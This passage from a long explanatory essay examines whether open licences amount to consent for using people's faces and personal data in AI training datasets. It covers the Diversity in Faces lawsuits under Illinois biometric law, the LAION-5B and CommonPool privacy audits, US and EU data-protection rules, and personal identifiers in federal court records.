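2. Many of the people in licensed photographs are not the licensor.
3. Only the person pictured, or someone entitled to act for them, can agree to a use of their face.
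4. So a licence does not show that the people pictured agreed.
5. Nobody should use people's faces to train software without their agreement.
6. So a builder who has checked only the licence should not train on the pictures.

The claim about what a licence covers is legal, and the licence texts support it. Many of the people pictured are not the licensor, which is a matter of fact. The claim that only the person pictured can agree is a legal rule in some places, including Illinois, and an ethical claim elsewhere. The claim that training on faces requires agreement is mainly ethical, because the law in many places doesn't require it.

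The first four lines are enough to show that the inference from licence to consent fails. They don't show that anybody did wrong by using the pictures, because a builder might reply that consent was never necessary. Most of the objections to Prabhu and Birhane are about whether builders need consent, so even if those objections are right, the inference still fails.

Some of their evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. Chang's case illustrates the problem well, but a court dismissed it without ruling on her privacy. Creative Commons wrote its licences, so its statement is good evidence of what they cover, but the organisation has no special authority on the ethics of training.

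The withdrawals are the weakest evidence, because an institution may take a dataset offline for fear of a lawsuit or bad publicity, or because nobody wants to maintain it. If the University of Washington had kept MegaFace online, the licences would still not have shown that anyone in it had consented. Tiny Images went offline because of its labels, not because of licences. The withdrawals show that pressure partly worked, though copies of several datasets kept circulating.

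Prabhu and Birhane also describe MegaFace and Diversity in Faces as a "CC-BY heist". The label is inaccurate for MegaFace, because most of its photographs had licences that prohibited commercial use, which CC BY allows. Birhane's 2022 doctoral thesis replaces the 2020 paper's example of MegaFace with MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrities' faces. MegaFace is the safer example, because all its photographs came from YFCC100M and so had Creative Commons licences. It is much less clear that the pictures in MS-Celeb-1M did. If they didn't, the withdrawal of that dataset is irrelevant to the fallacy.

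They gave better evidence elsewhere in the paper. In Open Images, they found pictures of children that had come from Flickr without consent, and the person who uploaded the image they cite confirmed this. That is direct evidence of a licensed picture without consent, but they don't say how many such pictures they found.

By contrast, a table in the paper lists zero "consensual images" for each of six collections, from ImageNet to Google's private JFT-300M. That figure can hardly be right, because some of the hundreds of millions of pictures must be self-portraits by people who wouldn't mind their use. A safer claim is that none of the makers asked for consent.

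### Objections and replies

Dataset makers could fairly object that hardly anyone ever inferred consent from a licence. Prabhu and Birhane quote nobody who did. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Sony AI, calls the same mistake the "Creative Commons loophole" and attributes it to the makers of "some datasets", but names and quotes none of them. The statements dataset makers published were about copyright. The YFCC100M team called its collection "free and legal to use", and IBM's team reported that it had checked the licences. Both teams may never have thought about the people in the pictures, or may have thought about them and decided that consent was unnecessary, and neither of these would be a fallacy.

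This point is right about what people believed, and the word "fallacy" probably claims too much about their beliefs, but that matters less in practice. If a team checks permission only with a licence filter, the filter determines which strangers' faces go into the dataset, whatever the team believes about consent. People who read "free and legal to use" may also well conclude what the original team never stated.

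Other defenders might say that a licence makes the consent of the people pictured more likely, even if it doesn't prove it. On this view, people who post a friend's picture often know roughly what that friend would tolerate, and someone whose picture has been in a public album for ten years without complaint presumably doesn't object to strangers seeing it. They might add that a dataset builder has to start with some evidence, even if it's imperfect.

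The two men who sued over Diversity in Faces, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, show how weak that evidence is. Vance had nearly 19,000 public photographs on Flickr, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Microsoft's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022), and at least 61 of them were in the dataset. He appeared in some, and at least one showed people he didn't know. Janecyk had 24 photographs in the dataset and appeared in at least one. He liked to photograph people on the streets of Chicago, and he didn't know the names of most of them. Those strangers had given no sign of willingness to anyone. Since YFCC100M contained only licensed pictures, both men had chosen open licences, yet both objected when companies measured their faces. Their choice was fair evidence only that they would let people copy a photograph.

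Janecyk's street photographs also raise the question of whether people have much privacy in public. Anybody on the pavement can see a passer-by's face, and in the United States a photographer can generally take a picture of it. Andrews and colleagues explain that research ethics rules also tend to treat data that is already public as "minimal risk", so a project that collects millions of public pictures may never go before an ethics board. It seems odd to forbid a computer from looking at a photograph that a human may look at.

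But a passer-by forgets the face within minutes, and can't measure it and compare it with a million others. Hundreds of people may have seen the women in ImageNet's beach pictures without learning who they were, whereas Prabhu and Birhane could find out with a face-search website. Many of the pictures in these datasets weren't taken in public, as the tags "wedding" and "family" suggest. The objection is also stronger for some uses than for others. It seems reasonable to train software on street scenes to detect pedestrians, but much less so to train it to tell one pedestrian from another.

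If the use is acceptable because the people photographed were in public, the licence is also irrelevant. The same argument would justify training on a street photograph under full copyright, subject to any action the copyright holder could take. Someone who relies on this argument is therefore no longer inferring consent from the licence and is defending the use of the pictures on other grounds.

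In practice, scale is the hardest objection to answer. A dataset builder can't write to a million strangers, and might have to run face recognition on them just to find out who they are. A federal judge accepted a version of this objection in Zellmer's case against Facebook under the Illinois law. Zellmer did not use Facebook, but his face had appeared in photographs there. The judge said that Facebook could not be put in the "impossible position" of getting consent from "every stranger whose face happened to be caught on camera", as quoted in Business Law Today's *Current Month (June 2024)* (2024). An appeal court later rejected that reasoning because the law's wording also protects people who don't use Facebook. Amazon and Microsoft had made a similar argument about Diversity in Faces.

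The obvious reply is that people haven't consented just because asking them would be difficult. A hospital that cannot reach its former patients doesn't have their agreement to a study. It has to argue that it may go ahead without it, perhaps because the research is valuable and the risk to the patients is low. Dataset makers can argue the same way, but they have to defend that claim openly and can't rely on a licence tag to justify it.

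Andrews and colleagues propose that dataset makers get explicit, informed consent from every identifiable person. For children, they recommend getting both a guardian's consent and the child's own agreement, and say that a child's refusal should be final even if the guardian consents. They also want an easy way to withdraw that people know about, unlike FFHQ's. Some makers of face datasets have already obtained consent, so it is possible.

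However, their proposals are for datasets that test whether software works fairly and reliably, and a test set can be far smaller than a training set. They concede that some of their ideas for managing withdrawal may not be feasible at every scale, and warn that people may withdraw after agreeing, which reduces the dataset. The scale objection therefore still applies to collections of many millions of faces. Their makers must choose between collecting fewer people, leaving people out, and justifying the use without consent.

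The Sony team also argues that the law already requires consent, which somewhat overstates the case. It cites the GDPR, a Chinese data protection law and the Illinois law. It treats any image containing a face as biometric data under the GDPR, but an ordinary snapshot usually isn't. The team also notes elsewhere that consent is not the only legal basis for using personal data. Its argument is stronger for Illinois, where the Diversity in Faces plaintiffs sued.

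### The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act

Illinois passed the Act in 2008, when businesses were starting to use fingerprints and similar measurements for payments and security checks. According to a court brief Google (2024) filed in its own defence, legislators had in mind the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that held shoppers' fingerprints.

The Act applies to "biometric identifiers", which include fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of "hand or face geometry" but expressly exclude photographs. Before a private organisation obtains someone's identifier, it must tell them and get a written release from them or their legally authorised representative. It may not sell, lease, trade or "otherwise profit from" the identifier. Google's brief describes the ban on sales as absolute, applying even if the customer consents.

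Many privacy laws depend on a regulator to enforce them, but the Illinois Act lets the people affected sue. They can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, without having to prove a financial loss. If 1 per cent of the roughly one million faces in Diversity in Faces belonged to people in Illinois, a company that negligently obtained their measurements would owe $10 million, or $50 million if it had been reckless. Google counted more than 2,000 proposed class actions under the Act in eight years. The state has since lowered the potential damages, and Capitol News Illinois reported that a federal judge applied the change to a case already under way.

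The Act requires an organisation to get a release from the person whose face it measures, and that person must first learn what the organisation is collecting and why. A Creative Commons licence is very different because it comes from the photographer, who often cannot know that anyone will measure a face in the picture.

### The suits over Diversity in Faces

Vance sued IBM in January 2020, and Janecyk joined him. They claimed that IBM had measured Illinois residents' faces without permission and given the measurements to others. A summary of the complaint, *Class Action Accuses IBM of 'Flagrant Violations' of Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, adds that recipients could trace each set of measurements back to a Flickr account, and from there to other pictures of the same person and their friends. In July 2020 the two men also sued Microsoft and Google, which had allegedly downloaded the dataset.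 They brought similar cases against Amazon and FaceFirst, a face-recognition company.

IBM asked the judge to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. IBM's main argument about the Act was that it excludes photographs, and that all of IBM's measurements came from photographs. Judge Charles Kocoras disagreed in *Vance v. IBM* (Kocoras, 2020). Following earlier rulings, he held that the Act covers measurements of a face however someone takes them, including from a photograph. A later court reached the same conclusion in a case against Clearview AI, according to Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*.

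Kocoras dropped a claim that IBM had failed to publish a schedule for deleting the data, because an appeal court had held that companies owe that duty to the public in general. The claim about consent went ahead because the same court had held that companies owe the duty to obtain consent to each individual, who suffers a real injury when a company ignores it.

Microsoft also raised the photograph argument, and Judge James Robart of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected it in March 2021 in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Microsoft's Motion to Dismiss* (2021). He reasoned that the legislature excluded anything derived from a photograph from the Act's second category, "biometric information", but put no such limit on biometric identifiers, which include scans of face geometry.

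Microsoft also argued that it had only received the data from IBM. Robart replied that the Act applies to anyone who obtains biometric data in any way, including by downloading it, even without contact with the person measured. He saw "nothing absurd" in making companies that acquire large datasets follow the same rules. On the same day, Robart (2021) let the consent claim against Amazon continue in *Vance et al v. Inc*.

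If these rulings are right, a company that reuses a dataset can't defend itself by saying that somebody else collected the pictures and measured the faces. But Robart and Kocoras were only deciding which claims the plaintiffs could pursue, and neither found that a company had broken the law.

The evidence showed that Microsoft had done very little with the data. Two people had downloaded it in February 2019. One was a contractor in Washington state who was working out how to compare face-recognition products, including one Microsoft was thinking of buying. He looked at some of the pictures, ran Microsoft's software on them and decided they were no use because they were poor quality and didn't look like passport photographs. The other was a student intern in New York who needed several pictures of each person. She gave up after about half an hour, having found that the dataset didn't have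 them. Both said they had no interest in IBM's facial measurements.

In October 2022 Robart ruled for Microsoft in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. He reasoned that an Illinois law normally applies only to events that occur "primarily and substantially in Illinois", and the downloads had taken place in Washington and New York. Microsoft might have stored encrypted fragments of the data in Chicago, but the consent rule covers obtaining data rather than storing it. The plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had uploaded their photographs there, but they had uploaded them to Flickr, not to Microsoft. Robart expressly left Microsoft's other arguments about the consent rule undecided.

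Robart decided one claim, unjust enrichment, on its merits. He found no evidence that Microsoft had gained anything from the plaintiffs' measurements. Another claim, that Microsoft had illegally profited from the data by improving its products, had failed in 2021, when he reasoned that such a broad reading of the law would ban the sale of any product with biometric technology in it.

Amazon won the same day for the same reasons, according to *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits* by Perkins Coie, the law firm that defended Google. Amazon's staff and contractors had looked at the data in Washington and Georgia and also found it unsuitable. Perkins Coie notes that Robart did not rule on the argument that it is impossible to get consent from unidentified people.

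The case against IBM looked stronger because IBM had measured the faces itself. But its researchers had done the work in New York and stored it on computers there, so the company might well have won on territory too. Kocoras cut some claims that duplicated others, as Biometric Update's *One biometric data privacy case dismissed, two more pared back by judges* reported, and in May 2023 the plaintiffs permanently dropped the rest before the court settled the territory question. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* describes this as an agreement between the two sides. The case against FaceFirst ended the same way in October 2023.

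The case against Google lasted longest. In March 2024 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the claims under the Act because the plaintiffs had described nothing that Google did in Illinois. Oberly, in *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons*, found only one earlier class action under the Act that had been dismissed on this ground before the evidence stage. Freeman let the plaintiffs revise their complaint, and they added that Google had offices in Chicago, where engineers worked on its Pixel phones, which have used face recognition. Google objected that nothing connected those engineers to IBM's dataset.

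At a hearing that October, Freeman seemed more sympathetic but still warned that the case would be over if "nothing important with the dataset happened in Illinois", as quoted in Courthouse News' *After setbacks, Google privacy suit moves forward*. In December she allowed the claims about consent and unjust enrichment to proceed but rejected the claim that Google had illegally profited, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flickr Users Advance Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database* (2024). Google settled in October 2025. Neither MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) nor Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* could report the terms.

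| Company | How the case ended | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Won, October 2022 | Territory, and no evidence of a benefit |
| Amazon | Won, October 2022 | Territory, and no evidence of a benefit |
| IBM | Plaintiffs dropped it, May 2023 | Agreement between the parties |
| FaceFirst | Plaintiffs dropped it, October 2023 | Agreement between the parties |
| Google | Settled, October 2025 | Settlement on undisclosed terms |

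The June 2024 ruling on Zellmer's appeal would also make a future plaintiff's case harder. The higher court rejected the argument about impossible consent but still ruled for Facebook. It held that the Act covers only data "capable of identifying" a person, as Perkins Coie's *Biometric Identifiers Must Identify* explains, and that Facebook's "face signatures" could not do this. The ruling contradicts Andrews and colleagues, who had written a year earlier that the Act applies whether or not a scan can identify anyone. An IBM researcher testified that the measurements in Diversity in Faces were "never intended to identify any particular individual", but that does not show they were incapable of it. The plaintiffs maintained that the measurements could identify them, and no court settled the point.

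The companies did not defend themselves with the Creative Commons fallacy either. Kocoras's ruling and both Microsoft rulings set out the companies' arguments at length. None of those arguments is that an open licence amounted to consent, and the rulings don't mention the licences. The best test would have been one of Vance's pictures of himself, because he chose the licence and IBM measured his face. A company could have argued that he had agreed to something, but it would still have had to explain how a licence to copy a photograph, chosen years before IBM began its work, could be a written release for measurements he knew nothing about.

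## 2021 to 2026: audits of scraped datasets after their release

The makers of the Flickr datasets chose photographs with open licences. From 2021 LAION, a German nonprofit, published much larger lists of pictures from across the web without selecting them by licence, and in 2023 another group of researchers published a similar list called CommonPool. Most of the pictures are presumably under ordinary copyright, with no public licence. CommonPool still has a Creative Commons licence, but its makers applied it to the list, not to the pictures.

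### An open licence on a list of links

CommonPool's makers started with pages saved between 2014 and 2022 in Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. They extracted each picture's address and alt text, the short description a page supplies for people who can't see the picture. They then downloaded 16.8 billion pictures, ran software to discard sexual or other offensive material and to mark faces, removed copies of pictures used in standard tests, and ended up with 12.8 billion.

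The published dataset is only a table. Each row contains a picture's address, its description and some technical details, and anyone who wants the pictures runs a script that downloads them from the original websites. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that the CC BY 4.0 licence applies to the table and not to the pictures.

The makers could hardly have licensed more than that, since they didn't own the pictures. They didn't write the descriptions either, although most of these are probably too short to be protected by copyright.

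CommonPool's makers wrote that it was for academic research and that they did not condone using it to train models for public release, but its CC BY licence allows any commercial use. A company that reads only the licence would not learn of their objection.

Problems in a scraped dataset tend to surface late. Its makers never look at most of the pictures, and a person who opens the table sees only web addresses and text. To check it, an outsider must download the pictures and have people examine them. The people pictured could recognise themselves, but few know the dataset exists. LAION's team pointed to a search website as a way for people to find their own pictures, but the site also let strangers look other people up, and it has since gone offline. CommonPool came out in April 2023, and the researchers who audited it downloaded their copy two years later.

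### LAION-5B

LAION-5B, released in 2022, drew on the same web archive. According to LAION's statement on its safety review, the dataset contained more than 5.85 billion entries, all of them links. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, although the dataset's makers had advised against using it in released systems without careful investigation.

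On 19 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew it that day and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries. LAION had removed 2,236 links to suspected material, including the 1,008 that Stanford reported.

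LAION had filtered for illegal material before the original release, but the filters missed these links. 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online* quotes a reply to a researcher who had asked about such material: "there's no guarantee all of them are out". LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer worked. That upper bound is reasonable for material that child-protection organisations knew about in July 2024, but it can't cover material they had not yet found.

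LAION released the new version under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence best known for its use in software. It could have released the old, uncleaned version under the same licence.

The dataset also contained ordinary pictures of children. Human Rights Watch (2024) found personal photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, and warned that people could use models trained on such pictures to make convincing fakes of any child. LAION says it received 399 links from Human Rights Watch and could confirm private information in only some of them, but removed every match as a precaution. These figures are hard to compare because Human Rights Watch counted children and LAION counted links. The pictures were legal, so even a perfect filter for illegal material would have left them in.

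Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website with the pictures was responsible, because LAION's team were "not hosting any of these images". LAION didn't host the pictures, but its dataset still gave everyone who downloaded it a link to the records.

LAION argues that outsiders found these problems only because the dataset was open. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it is any better. This is a good argument for openness, and it means the known cases probably reflect which datasets people can inspect more than which are worst. But openness doesn't help the people in the pictures much, since anyone who copied the dataset before LAION withdrew it could keep it.

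### The CommonPool audit

CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. CommonPool's makers disclosed at release that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, and their download script blurs faces unless the user turns this off. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets about 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024.

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, downloaded the smallest version, a random sample of 12.8 million entries (0.1 per cent of the whole). About a fifth of the pictures were no longer available.

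Even 12.8 million entries are too many to examine by hand, so the team used software to narrow the search. One program extracted text from the pictures. Another, Microsoft's Presidio, flagged possible names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the descriptions. Presidio detected names in 1.3 million descriptions, but it also wrongly flagged random strings of digits as account numbers, so the team counted an item only after someone had checked it.

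The researchers counted résumés most carefully, and included cover letters. A search for terms such as "curriculum vitae" returned 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still had a picture to download. The researchers discarded everything that was illegible, obviously fake, or neither a résumé nor a cover letter, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a LinkedIn profile or news article had the same name and at least three other details in common, such as a middle name, job title, city or graduation year. They confirmed 168 matches.

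The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés in it scale up to about 168,000 in the whole. The team gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000, somewhat wider than an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval because they were estimating several things at once. Their headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range.

| What the team counted | Found | Entries searched | Estimate for all 12.8 billion |
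|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés and cover letters of people confirmed online | 168 | 12.8 million | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Pictures of human faces in which the blurring software found no face | 854 | 100,000 | 100 million to 119 million |
| Pictures from websites in children's privacy schemes | 315 | 12.8 million | 272,000 to 358,000 |

The résumé figure is conservative in some ways, because it leaves out people with no public profile, résumés without the search words and most résumés in languages other than English. Scaling up the 805 legible documents in the same way would give about 800,000, though some of those may belong to invented people. But the estimate counts pictures, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so the paper's later figure of "136,000 individuals' resumes" probably includes some people more than once.

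Most of the 168 gave contact details, and 112 gave a physical address. Some disclosed a disability, a criminal record, a religion or a government identity number. The documents also contained information about people who weren't looking for a job, such as referees' phone numbers and the birth dates of applicants' children. Even if an applicant wanted their career history to be public, that doesn't mean their referees agreed to have their details published.

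The team also found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and US social security numbers, but did not estimate how many the full dataset contains. They traced one social security number to a military document that a social media account in the same name had posted. CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed the document from the dataset.

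Another search, for full names paired with sensitive facts, found 22 entries that revealed a named person's sexual orientation, 42 that revealed religion and 81 that revealed race or ethnicity. Some concerned celebrities or religious leaders, whose details were already well known. Others concerned people who were not public figures, such as a high school student who had given a news website an interview and a photograph about attending a queer event. The student had chosen to tell that website's readers, but probably did not imagine that the picture and caption would become training data.

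### Faces, captions and hidden location data

The team tested the blurring by running Amazon's face-detection software on 100,000 random entries. They then examined the 1,445 pictures in which it found a face and CommonPool's software found none. Of these, 854 showed real people, 357 were drawings and 234 contained no face. If the same rate of missed real faces, 0.854 per cent of entries, holds across the whole dataset, the blurring missed about 109 million pictures of real people, which is in the middle of the range in the table.

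CommonPool's software caught most faces. Amazon's software found at least one face in about 19,000 of the 100,000 pictures, and CommonPool's missed every face in 854 of those, or fewer than one in twenty. But the dataset is so large that even this small error rate leaves a great many people unblurred. The true number is probably higher than the estimate, because Amazon's software also misses faces and because the estimate ignores group pictures in which CommonPool's software found only some of the faces.

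However, most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20, and few people could recognise a stranger at that size. Most of the 100 million pictures are therefore not clear portraits, although the team did find many high-quality ones. Among the 854 pictures, 52 came with a name and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. If that rate holds throughout the dataset, about 6 million pictures show a young child's face unblurred, though an estimate from only 48 cases is rough.

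The blurring script uses the table to locate every face that the software found. A user who wants faces can also use those positions to extract them.

CommonPool's makers removed offensive text but didn't filter out personal information such as email addresses or identity numbers. Blurring a face achieves little if the caption names the person. A filter for personal information would have helped only partly, because tools like Presidio raise many false alarms and miss details that don't follow a standard pattern. Hong and colleagues conclude that no automatic cleaning can remove all personal information at this scale.

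Cameras also save details inside picture files, and the download script extracts them. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had location tags. When the team examined 5,000 of these pictures, 28.6 per cent contained precise coordinates, and roughly 6 per cent of those also included a full name. Many people don't know that the pictures they post contain this information.

The evidence about children is more limited. The team found a passport, birth certificates and a picture of an unconscious child in hospital, captioned with the child's full name and condition. But the table's estimate of 272,000 to 358,000 pictures counts every picture from websites in certain children's privacy schemes, and most of those pictures are not personal. Only 14 of the 315 pictures in the sample showed a child's face.

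Some websites had withdrawn access since 2023, and 19 per cent of the failed downloads failed because the website refused permission. Hong and colleagues read these refusals as an explicit rejection of consent. That reading may be too strong, since many websites block automatic downloads just to save money. The descriptions stay in the table after the pictures have gone, and people who downloaded the dataset earlier may still have both.

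Outsiders can't easily check individual examples, because the team changed details to protect the people concerned. The ethics board at the team's university decided that the study did not involve human subjects, since the data came from the web.

### What American law means by "publicly available"

Everything in CommonPool was on the open web when its makers collected it, so they could call it "publicly available" in the everyday sense. But in some American states the phrase also has a legal meaning that determines whether privacy law applies.

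Oregon's privacy law, as quoted by Reynolds in *The 'paradox' of publicly available data*, excludes from "personal data" any information that is lawfully available through government records or "widely distributed media", or that an organisation reasonably believes the person concerned "lawfully made available to the public". California at first excluded only government records, but since 2023 its exclusion has been about as broad as Oregon's. California's exclusion does not cover information that someone shared with a limited audience, or biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge.

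Suppose a job seeker in Oregon posts a résumé on a public web page, and it mentions a disability and gives a former manager's phone number. A company that finds the page can reasonably conclude that the job seeker made their own details public, including the disability, but not that the manager made the phone number public, because the job seeker posted it.

A dataset builder usually has less information than that. Three image-hosting services supplied 134 of the 168 confirmed résumés, and a copy on such a service doesn't show who uploaded it. Hong and colleagues argue that collecting billions of items with a program can't provide a "reasonable basis" for believing that each person made their own information public, and that CommonPool as a whole therefore falls outside the exclusion.

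That argument is convincing for pictures of other people and for copies of unknown origin. It is weaker for news photographs, because "widely distributed media" is a separate ground that doesn't depend on who posted the picture. Reynolds reads the exclusions more broadly and thinks they leave people unprotected when companies scrape social media profiles, home addresses or criminal histories, including expunged convictions. Neither article cites a court decision on a scraped training set, so the question is still open.

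Hong and colleagues also overstate how well Oregon law protects children. They write that nobody can avoid the state's consent rule by taking a child's details from a public website, because the law treats all children's data as sensitive. But by their own account, sensitive data is a kind of personal data, and personal data excludes publicly available information. The consent rule would apparently not cover a child's details that met the definition of publicly available. A better argument is that children's details rarely meet that definition, since an adult usually posts them.

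These laws also leave out many organisations. California's applies to businesses that have revenue above $25 million, trade in the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Oregon's generally applies to organisations that handle the data of 100,000 residents, and has covered many nonprofits since July 2025. In California, a university that publishes a dataset may be exempt even though a large company that trains on it is not.

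No general federal law fills the gaps, and the laws for particular industries treat public information differently. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig explain in a law review article on generative AI that the financial privacy rule excludes most publicly available information. The health privacy law has no such exemption, but it binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors. A hospital must therefore keep protecting its copy of a leaked medical picture, while a dataset builder who finds the picture online probably owes the patient nothing under that law.

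Copyright is not part of any of these definitions, so an open licence on a dataset does not affect whether the information in it is legally public.

### How the GDPR treats data from the open web

The GDPR does not exclude public information. If the job seeker lives in Lisbon, the résumé and the manager's phone number are personal data wherever a dataset builder finds them.

The regulation clearly applies to builders and users in the EU. It can also apply to organisations elsewhere if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. European regulators used the monitoring rule against Clearview AI, the American face-search company. It is less certain whether collecting web pages once for a general image dataset also counts as monitoring.

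Where the GDPR applies, a builder needs one of six legal grounds to use a résumé, and an open licence isn't one of them. For a scraped dataset, the realistic choices are consent, which nobody has asked for, and legitimate interests, which requires the builder's reasons to pass a balancing test. Hong and colleagues think the test may go against builders because the material is sensitive and nobody expected this use. The GDPR also allows organisations to collect only the data they need, and Hong and colleagues doubt that training a general image model requires 136,000 résumés.

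Legitimate interests alone do not justify using the information about the disability, because health data is a special category under the GDPR. The builder must also meet an exception in Article 9, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research with safeguards.

Another exception covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject". It may well apply to the job seeker, who disclosed their own disability publicly, though Hong and colleagues argue that publishing something for one audience doesn't necessarily release it for every use. It can't apply to the unconscious child, because a news website or blog published that picture. To rely on this exception, a builder has to know who posted each item, and CommonPool's table doesn't record that.

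Hong and colleagues sometimes apply the GDPR's special categories too broadly. Like Andrews and colleagues, they treat every face image as biometric data, though an ordinary snapshot usually isn't. They list children's information as a special category in one passage and correctly say it isn't in another. The GDPR protects children through other rules.

An organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must also normally tell that person its source and purpose. If contacting people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the organisation may publish the information instead. LAION has done this with an online notice and an email address for removal requests. This is probably the most anyone can do for billions of pictures, but the job seeker in Lisbon would have to come across LAION's website to see the notice.

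The right to erasure has the same problem. A person can ask a dataset's builder to delete their data, and can object if the builder relies on legitimate interests to use it. But they must first know that the dataset exists, and then show the builder which of its billions of entries is theirs. Deleting that entry also doesn't remove it from copies that people have already downloaded.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR in late 2026

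In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI systems, subject to conditions. Data with names replaced by codes would also stop being personal data for anyone without the means to identify the people it describes.

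In the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, a compromise text of May 2026 deleted the rule on AI training, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported. The Council restored the rule in the position it agreed on 21 October, which it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data.

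The Council's new Article 88bis would let an organisation use personal data without consent to develop or run an AI system, on the basis of legitimate interests. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), many developers already claim this basis, but its legality is disputed. People would keep their right to object.

Critics and supporters disagree about how much of the balancing test would remain. In *AI*, the privacy campaign group noyb quotes Max Schrems, who calls the text "digital expropriation", and says that a company's interest would automatically be assumed to outweigh everyone else's. KIberblick expects the test to survive because it is part of the legal ground that the new article refers to. If the text becomes law, courts will probably have to decide. noyb also says that Germany supported the position, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports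 that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

The Council would also allow special-category data in training material if it is there only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the system's output and away from third parties. This could help a company that trains a model in private, but it would help the makers of an open dataset like CommonPool much less, because publishing a dataset gives it to third parties.

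As of early December 2026, none of this is law. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, which it must do before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission.

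## 2008 to 2026: people exposed by government records and donated genomes

Documents that US federal employees write as part of their jobs have no US copyright, unlike most of the pictures in CommonPool. Some of these documents have exposed living people's Social Security numbers. In 2026 the Justice Department also published files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that identified people he had abused.

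Users of openSNP, a website for sharing genetic data, chose to give up rights in data about their own bodies. They could not consent on behalf of their relatives, who have some of the same DNA.

### Government works, public records and files anyone can open

A US federal government work is one that a federal officer or employee produces as part of the job. A public record is a document that the law allows the public to inspect, whoever wrote it. A publicly available file is one that anybody can open, even if posting it was unlawful.

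A federal judge's opinion on a court's website is in the public domain in the United States, is a public record, and is publicly available. A brief that a private lawyer files in the same case is also a public record, but the lawyer or the client may own the copyright. A secret memo by a CIA analyst has no American copyright, but the public has no right to read it. If somebody leaks the memo, it becomes publicly available without becoming a public record.

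Even people who know the subject well can treat public court records as if they were all in the public domain. The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker introduced RECAP, a browser add-on that copies court documents its users have paid for into a free archive. The blog presents this as a way for people to use their rights under copyright law, which "expressly places government works in the public domain". That is true of judges' opinions and orders, but the parties and their lawyers write much of a case file. Copying their documents may still be lawful as fair use.

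Court files and government archives are open so that the public can check how judges and officials use their power. These records contain much personal data because they describe what happened to particular people. Whether anyone has removed that data depends on separate privacy rules and how well people follow them.

### Social Security numbers in court files

American banks and agencies use Social Security numbers to identify people, so a thief who has someone's number, name and birth date may be able to borrow money in that person's name. In 2002 Congress told the federal courts to write privacy rules for electronic documents. The rules took effect on 1 December 2007, according to the Judicial Conference of the United States (2024), the courts' policy-making body. Anyone who files a document must remove all but the last four digits of each Social Security number.

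Five months later Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that Carl Malamud had founded to put public documents online, reported finding personal identifiers in the opinions of the federal appeal courts. Its memo, *1,718 Personal Identifiers Found in Appellate Opinions* (2008), covered published opinions that contained a Social Security number or an Alien Number, which the government assigns to immigrants. Many of the opinions were still on the courts' own websites. They were clearly free of copyright because judges had written them.

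Public.Resource.Org then turned to the trial courts. By October 2008 it had run a scanning program over 2,706,431 PDF files from 32 of them, and the program had flagged 2,282. Public.Resource.Org rejected 613 of these as false alarms and confirmed Social Security numbers or other problems in the remaining 1,669, about one file in 1,600. It thought the program had probably missed many more.

In Washington, a lawyer seeking higher fees had filed the names, home addresses, ages and Social Security numbers of 67 children as evidence. The court had still not removed them almost three months after Public.Resource.Org first reported the problem. In a federal court in Illinois, staff had blacked out the judge's signature on sentencing orders but left the defendant's Social Security number and birth date, just over an inch away, unredacted or badly redacted.

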